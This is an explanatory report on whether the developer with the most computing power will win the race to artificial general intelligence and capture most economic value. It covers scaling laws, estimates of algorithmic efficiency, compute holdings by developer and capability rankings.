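# Does scaling compute lead to a single winner in artificial general intelligence, and would the winner capture most of the economic value?

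## The winner-take-all argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable cognitive work people do, though definitions differ on how much it must be able to do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while some economists mean a system that can perform every task a human can. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and they buy or rent very large amounts of computing power to do so.

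Many people in and around the AI industry expect a single developer to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reason that computing power limits progress, so the developer with the most of it will reach AGI first, stay ahead, and then collect most of what workers now earn. Others expect rivals to catch up quickly and competition to shift most of the gains to the people and firms that use AI.

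### Models, weights and compute

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training means adjusting the weights over a great many examples until the outputs are good. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. This is why the theft and free publication of weights often come up in arguments about who will win. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights and run it. A rival who cannot get the weights may still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

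Engineers measure compute, short for computing power, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Research compute is used for experiments that improve a developer's methods, excluding the final training run. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for the developer itself. Training costs a large amount once per model, while inference costs a small amount each time a user asks a question. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a polemical preprint on the economics of the industry, Grogan (2026) puts the cost of training OpenAI's models at about $43,000 for GPT-2 (2019), $4–5 million for GPT-3 (2020), $60–100 million for GPT-4 (2023) and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 (2025).

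Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. For example, GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Outsiders can usually test only released models, so most published comparisons leave out unreleased ones.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Put step by step, the argument runs as follows.

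1. Compute is the binding constraint on reaching AGI: given what developers have now, more compute would speed progress more than an increase in any other input, such as researchers or data.
2. Whoever has the most compute arrives first and stays ahead.
3. AGI replaces human labour across the economy.
4. The developer collects payment for most of what its system produces.

If all four hold, the leader captures most economic value. Each of them can be true, however, while the next is false.

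A developer's lead can be short even when compute is scarce. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that lack of access to large quantities of compute has been a main obstacle for companies trying to join the frontier, yet other groups, including open-source developers, have matched the leading models within a few months or years. The paper also considers what would happen if pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, stopped yielding gains. More companies would then reach the same ceiling and compete from there.

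A developer could also keep a lasting lead in AGI without the technology replacing most labour. AGI as defined above covers cognitive work, so automating a plumber's job would also require robots. Even in offices, firms may not make full use of what a system can do. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* (2025) that the real difficulty in deployment would be changing how companies work. His example was forecasting at a multinational, where people sent faxes around and somebody copied the numbers into an interoffice memo until spreadsheets and email changed the process.

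Finally, AI could replace labour everywhere without making its developer rich. Suppose a company used to pay $1,000 for a piece of legal work, and an AI system can now do it for $10 of computing. A lone seller could charge close to $1,000. Two sellers with equally good systems would undercut each other until the price came near $10, and the customer would save about $990. The system creates the same value in both cases, but competition reduces value capture, the part of that value the maker keeps as profit. When rival products become interchangeable and price falls toward cost, the product has undergone commoditisation.

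A little arithmetic shows how much the conclusion needs. Let *a* be the share of world output that AI labour produces, *s* the share of that output which comes from the leader's system, and *m* the part of its value which the leader keeps as profit. The leader's profit, as a share of world output, is then

*a* × *s* × *m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.3. None of these is small, yet the leader would receive only 9% of everything the world produces. That would make it by far the most profitable company in history, but 91% would still go to everybody else. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.8 for their product to exceed one half. The premise that the leader "stays ahead" therefore has to mean that it stays far enough ahead that few customers settle for the second-best system.

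### What there is to win, and who might win it

"Winning" AI can mean holding a capability lead, where one developer's best model can do things that no rival's model can. It can also mean having a large market share, which is a fraction of what customers spend on AI, or receiving a large share of world output, which includes all goods and services. People often switch between these measures within a single argument, although a developer can gain on one while losing on another.

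Coding assistants are an example. In a second interview with Nadella, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that these tools had revenue of about $500 million a year at the end of 2024, nearly all of it from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. A year later, by his figures, the market had grown to $5–6 billion a year and Microsoft's share had fallen below a quarter, though Copilot's own revenue had roughly doubled. Nadella replied that he would take a modest share of a much bigger market, as Microsoft had done when computing moved to the cloud.

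The gap between market share and share of world output is even larger. In his first interview with Nadella, Dwarkesh Patel cited the $13 billion a year in AI revenue that Microsoft had recently reported. That was about 0.013 per cent of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion.

The leader may also be a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a country, or a layer of the industry. If it is a country, competition among that country's own firms hardly matters to the result. The layers are linked by sales. Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, whose models other firms build into applications, and the profit can go to any of these layers. A chip designer could earn money from every contestant while no model developer earned much. In his first interview with Patel, Nadella, whose company Microsoft is a hyperscaler (an operator of one of the largest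 clouds), said he was confident that hyperscalers would capture some of the value. He reasoned that if intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, each further step takes a multiple of the previous compute, which benefits whoever can supply that much.

Economists distinguish several situations that the phrase "single winner" blurs together. In a winner-take-all market, a small edge or an early start leads to one seller holding nearly all the sales. Messaging apps tend toward this outcome because people join the one their friends already use. A natural monopoly arises when one supplier can serve everybody at lower cost than two could, as with the water mains under a street. In an oligopoly, a few sellers share the market, as Boeing and Airbus do in large passenger jets.

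First-mover advantage is weaker than any of these. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. He reserves "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. Amazon's early lead in cloud computing was only a first-mover advantage. Amazon was far ahead, and investors told Nadella it was too late for Microsoft to succeed, but Microsoft went on to build one of the largest cloud businesses.

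Large AI models have some of the cost structure of a natural monopoly, since training is expensive and the same model can then serve many customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds economies of scope, meaning savings from using one product in many lines of business, since the same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code. But the paper forecasts a highly concentrated market with a small number of players, which is an oligopoly.

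### Statements of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its strongest form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he was writing about power rather than profit. Bostrom, as quoted by Sytsma, says a project or state has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This version does not need the premise about payment, because an actor that can dominate the world does not depend on customers. Sceptics answered that imitation and the movement of capital reduce technological leads, at least while progress is continuous. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage.

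Anthropic presented a commercial version of the winner-take-all argument to investors in 2023. It sought up to $5 billion over two years, mostly to build frontier models. Its pitch deck, which leaked that spring, described models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". *Anthropic Observations* (2023), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the deck's claim about competition: whoever gets ahead in the next wave can build an unstoppable lead. The deck described this as being "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

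Readers disagreed about whom "anyone" covered. If it included OpenAI, Anthropic was predicting a single winner. Some commentators thought it might mean only newcomers. In that case, two or so established developers would keep pace with each other and everyone else would give up, because a challenger that spent billions to catch up would then face price cuts or a better model that the incumbents had held back. These commentators compared this with Intel and AMD in processors. Startups also oversell in pitch decks. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI risks, concludes that key decision-makers appear to believe claims about first-mover advantage, accurate or not.

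A more recent pitch relies on compute itself. In a 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors that its infrastructure gave it an edge over Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*). The memo was probably a response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners, for safety reasons. Some observers doubted that Anthropic had enough inference compute to offer so large a model widely. A developer may train the best model and still be unable to serve everyone who wants it.

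Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to countries. His essay series Situational Awareness (2024) describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. He compares the advantage it would bring to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, when the two armies were of similar size but the coalition had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would matter as much as the coalition's lead did. If AI systems improve AI systems fast enough (an intelligence explosion), a lead of a few months might be enough.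 He also expects robots to automate physical work. Economic growth could then reach tens of per cent a year, and within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than those behind it.

Aschenbrenner bases this argument on algorithms as well as compute. He credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and thinks the American advantage in them could soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He also thinks the United States could lose its lead, because China could build power stations faster and could steal either the algorithms or the finished weights from poorly guarded laboratories. He therefore still expects a single winner, but does not claim that it must be whoever has the most compute.

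### Statements against it

The best-known early reply was a memo headed "We have no moat", which a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated to colleagues in April 2023. A moat, a term the investor Warren Buffett popularized, is a barrier that protects a business from competitors. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In their introduction, Patel and Ahmad (2023) noted that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

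Sernau's evidence was the burst of work that followed the early-March leak of the weights of LLaMA, a model by Facebook's parent company, Meta. Volunteers got it running on a laptop and even, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. They adapted it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the changes to a model's weights in a form up to several thousand times smaller, so that retuning costs about $100 and takes less than a day. These changes can be added on top of one another, so each person can build on earlier improvements. Koala, an open model, cost $100 to train, and in one comparison users either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference more than half the time.

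Sernau conceded that Google still had a slight edge in quality. But he saw no way to keep it while researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them, and he asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. These objections challenge two premises, that the leader will stay ahead and that customers will pay for its product. Sernau did name Meta as a winner, though, because the volunteers were building on its design and Meta could take their improvements back into its own products.

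Grogan made the same case three years later, citing stronger models. He argues that open-weight models now match commercial ones for most tasks, that training at scale gives no lasting protection from competitors, and that profit is moving to firms that build applications on models they can swap.

Nadella, whose position is more mixed, told Dwarkesh Patel that he did not see a winner-take-all market in models, just as he did not see one in cloud computing. He argued that corporate buyers insist on having several suppliers, that an open-source alternative always appears beside the closed products, and that governments would not let private companies dominate something so powerful. He considered consumer products different, and cited ChatGPT as a case where an early start had led to a lasting hold on users. He expected the industries that use AI to be bigger winners than the technology companies.

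By November he was blunter, saying in the second interview with Patel that model developers may suffer a "winner's curse" because they do the hard, expensive work and are then "one copy away" from commoditisation. A firm with its own data and good scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and context, could take an open model and train it further. Microsoft stood to gain from commoditisation, since it sells cloud capacity for many models and had rights to OpenAI's for another seven years. Dylan Patel objected that developers' margins were rising. Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models, had risen in 2025 from well below 40% to more than 60%, despite more competition.

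Dwarkesh Patel then described a case in which Nadella's reasoning would fail. Suppose models learn on the job, as people do, and copies of one model work all over the economy and pool what they learn. That model would soon be able to do every job, and a rival without its experience would be a poor substitute. Nadella agreed that if only one model were that widely deployed, received all the data and kept learning, the contest would be over. He did not expect this to happen in every field, country and kind of customer at once. He compared models to databases, since companies still use several types of database for different purposes.

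## How much of AI capability comes from compute

The first premise of the winner-take-all argument is that compute is the binding constraint on reaching AGI. Its main support is the scaling law, the finding that language models' errors fall along a smooth, predictable curve as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks this among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. But training methods have also improved over the same period, and better methods reach the same result with less compute. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods.

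### The scaling law

A language model first learns by predicting text. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on scale. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

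*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for limited model size, and *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for limited training text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The constants *A* and *B* scale the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

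Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes a compute budget *C* of roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. If it makes the best choice at each budget, the reducible loss is proportional to *C* raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 with the fitted exponents. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70).

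The table applies the formula to the training budget of Gopher, an earlier model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The last column turns the loss back into a probability, using a geometric average.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher's budget) | 0.24 | 1.93 | 14.5% |
| 10 times as much | 0.17 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
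| 100 times as much | 0.12 | 1.81 | 16.4% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.08 | 1.77 | 17.0% |
| No limit on compute or text | 0 | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten times as much compute as the previous one but lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

The law's advice to increase model size and text in roughly equal proportion has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three sets of figures for the models' sizes differed by up to 15.2%, but the choice of set hardly changed the recommended ratio of text to model size. The published constants are less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that they fit the underlying data poorly and conflict with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best way to divide a budget, so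 the losses in the table are only a rough guide. Extrapolation adds uncertainty too. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve where the formula implies a straight line, so predictions for large models depend somewhat on the size of the models used in the fit.

### What a lower loss is worth

Loss has no fixed relation to usefulness, so a fall in total loss from 1.93 to 1.86 is not necessarily trivial. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by building a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

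Benchmarks can magnify small differences like this one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. A model far below that difficulty scores close to zero, and improving it barely raises the score. Once its capability is near the difficulty, a small improvement raises the score a lot.

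On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Each rise of 0.55 units corresponded to models completing tasks about 7.6 times as long, measured by how long the tasks take people. Steady progress on the scale therefore corresponded to exponential growth in task length. The scaling law predicts how much compute a lower loss requires, but not which jobs models will be able to do after the next tenfold increase in compute, or what customers would pay for them.

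Loss is still a useful measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that models have improved at reasoning and mathematics as loss has fallen.

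Pretraining loss does not reflect what happens after pretraining, though, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks such as science problems or programming and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The figures below come from the charts in Kaplan's article, as given in a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed from the work of Ho and colleagues.

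| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its loss figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Within each company, however, higher capability did not require lower loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their capability scores rose by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 had lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Using public benchmark results, Ho and colleagues also rated o3 well above GPT-4.5 (2.51 against 2.09) and found that each successive Sonnet scored higher.

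These cases are evidence that capability does not come from pretraining alone. They are weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. Models such as o1 and o3 also use inference compute on every question, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The versions that Ho and colleagues ranked highest were often those set to reason at length. Part of the gain that seems to need no extra compute when one looks only at pretraining loss therefore did use more compute, in reinforcement learning and inference.

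### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from a better method at the same compute. Researchers express such gains as the amount of compute saved. If a new method needs 10^23 FLOP to match what an old one did with 3 × 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Researchers cannot observe this efficiency directly across the whole industry, so they usually infer it by attributing to algorithmic progress whatever improvement the growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, which is to subtract from the growth in output what extra labour and capital would explain and credit the rest to better techniques.

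*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard older study, used models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, using benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements made after pretraining.

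Another analysis, from December 2025, gave a much higher figure of between 16 and 60 times a year. It grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to measure how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median line gave 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold.

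That measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply repeat something a model has already done. It does not measure progress at the frontier, which is the extent to which better methods help a developer do what nobody has done before. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can use distillation.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. He argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so almost any later model with the same score would look like a great advance. The author recalculated without them and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median, and Shah conceded that those models had not driven the result. He still distrusted the method, with some reason,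 since the estimates for single capability levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and he forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year for one level of capability.

The three estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Only the two lower ones are very relevant to frontier models, and they can be compared with the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold, and raw compute accounts for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.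 If efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows about 25-fold, and raw compute accounts for 44%.

Compute and algorithms have each contributed about half of AI capability. This split assumes that the two contribute independently, but the evidence on large-scale methods suggests they may not.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training (about 170 times what Gopher used). Outsiders had usually assumed that the models used more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

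Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same argument on X that day. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that he attributes much of the recent gain to algorithms that get equal or better results from the same compute or less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their figures. If he is right, differences in method between companies can offset differences in the size of their training runs.

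The compute total covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Compute had therefore not merely moved from the first stage to the second, at least within the training of each model. The word "most" leaves more room for doubt. Another contributor to the thread observed that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP. The very best model may therefore have needed the biggest run, even though many near-frontier models did not.

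The figure also covers only the compute used to train the models, not the compute used for research. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments and to generate synthetic data, which is training material that models write. A company could keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP and still use far more than that on the experiments that made those runs efficient.

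### Efficiency gains that need scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually treat efficiency as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large models. To test this assumption, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to measure how much each had reduced the compute needed. Most had reduced it by less than a factor of two. Several improvements together gave a 7.9-fold reduction, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects. After adding other improvements described in earlier research, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the older estimate of 22,000-fold.

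They argue that most of the missing gain appears only when models get large. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply as the models grew, so its advantage widened.

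If a new method's loss falls faster with compute than an old method's, its efficiency advantage grows as budgets grow. Suppose, using invented exponents, that the old method's reducible loss falls as *C*^−0.10 and the new method's as *C*^−0.15, where *C* is compute as a multiple of the budget at which the two losses are equal. To match the old method at *C*, the new method needs *C*^(2/3), which makes it *C*^(1/3) times as efficient. That is a factor of 10 when *C* is 1,000 and 100 when *C* is a million. An observer who tracked only the largest models each year would record rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything after the new method.

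Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM.

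This is the best reply to those who credit algorithms rather than compute, because it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. If it is right, the same published idea helps the developer with the largest cluster most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, and notes that a frontier company may also keep some of its improvements secret.

However, the reply relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The reconstruction also ends in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another possible explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected computers to keep getting larger and looked for methods that would use the extra compute.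 If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found improvements that work at small scale.

Compute also matters because finding better methods takes experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained hundreds of models to learn how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Most of these runs used little compute. The largest budget in their fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of one per cent of Gopher's. But experiments that are too small can mislead. In 2020, based on an earlier scaling law, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making a model 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute and giving it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Many of the 2020 runs had used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and later work attributed the mistake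 partly to their small size. Developers followed the 2020 advice or something close to it, including for GPT-3, and trained large models on too little text. A laboratory without enough compute for mid-sized experiments risks similar errors, and will have trouble recognising a method whose benefits appear only at scale.

### What "binding" can mean

Inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with ovens and bakers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version for AI. Write *T* for training compute and *Q* for the quality of the algorithms, both in arbitrary units. Capability is then

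min(*Q*, *T*) × *T*,

where min means the smaller of the two. With *T* = 100 and *Q* = 50, capability is 5,000, and doubling either input brings it to 10,000. With *T* = 100 and *Q* = 100, doubling *Q* adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* still doubles capability, and doubling both quadruples it. In this formula compute is binding once algorithms have run ahead of it, and before that point the two matter equally.

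The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues shows that a developer can also have more compute than its data lets it use well. With Gopher's budget and the published constants, the formula recommends training on about 3 trillion tokens of text. If no more text existed and the model read each token once, making the model larger would reduce only the part of the loss caused by limited model size. Even an infinitely large model could not bring the loss below about 1.82, which leaves 55% of the reducible loss of the model trained with Gopher's budget. Beyond some point, the developer would gain more from new data, or from a way of learning more from existing data, than from any number of additional chips.

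The input that limits AI progress can change within a single company. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. On this account, fixing the problem let OpenAI use the accumulated research and idle chips together. If this is right, more chips would have done little for OpenAI's pretraining in 2025 but a great deal a year later. Capability scores did not accelerate as much as the fall in loss, so users benefited less than the loss curve suggests.

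Reinforcement learning has opened up a new way of using compute to improve AI. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that frontier capability scores began rising about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived that year, while pretraining loss barely moved. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Pretraining compute would then no longer be the constraint, although compute for reinforcement learning might be.

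Kaplan's two statements, that algorithms dominated past progress and that compute may be the most important resource, are therefore compatible. Algorithms can account for most of the measured gain even if a research laboratory would have found far fewer of them with half the chips.

A developer with very little compute cannot reach the frontier, and developers at the frontier can nearly always use more. But the evidence does not support the claim that the amount of compute alone determines capability, because efficiency varies too much between methods and probably between companies. A developer with twice the compute of its rival but half the efficiency has the same effective compute. Its extra chips help it pull ahead only if it can use them to improve its methods faster than its rival does.

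## Whether the developers with the most computing power are ahead

The second premise of the winner-take-all argument is that the developer with the most compute reaches artificial general intelligence first and stays ahead. If that is right, ranking AI developers by compute should give much the same order as ranking them by the capability of their models.

### Compute at the end of 2025

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have. The best outside estimates are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American developers in December 2025. The figures include every chip a developer uses for research, training or inference, whether owned or rented. The unit is the H100-equivalent. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, counts as 2.3.

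| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Predicted lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | under half a month |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1–2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2–3 months |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4–5 months |

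The last column is a rough calculation of how much the differences should matter. The figures given earlier for compute and algorithmic efficiency imply that effective compute grows by a factor *g* of between 12 and 25 a year. Suppose two developers have equally good methods and divide their compute in the same way, but one has *r* times as much. The other then reaches the same effective compute log *r* / log *g* years later. On these assumptions, a developer with half the compute is about three months behind. Even SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX (formerly xAI), should be only four or five months behind OpenAI.

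The estimate of OpenAI's computing power is the firmest, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that converting this capacity into a number of chips requires guessing which chips OpenAI was using, though an estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending gave a similar result. The evidence on Anthropic includes an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

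Compute is even harder to estimate for Google and Meta. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, about five million H100-equivalents, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses, such as the systems that recommend videos. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the models behind all these ranges involve some guesswork. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute, but outsiders cannot tell which of the two had more.

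Ranking companies by the chips they own would give a very different list. According to Epoch AI, the four largest owners were Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used. Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, but their efforts seem less mature than Google's or Meta's. Owning the chips has therefore been neither necessary nor sufficient for leading in AI.

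### The rankings

The capability rankings appear to fit the compute estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are near the top of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. But the scale only covers models released up to 17 November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and it reduces each model's capabilities to one number.

Another ranking comes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), an article on the economics of the model business, cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index 2026 that put the top four developers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, within 25 points of one another. At a gap of 25 points, users should prefer the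 higher-rated model about 54% of the time. OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as xAI but had no advantage that most users would notice. Meta, which probably had more compute than xAI, was not in the top four.

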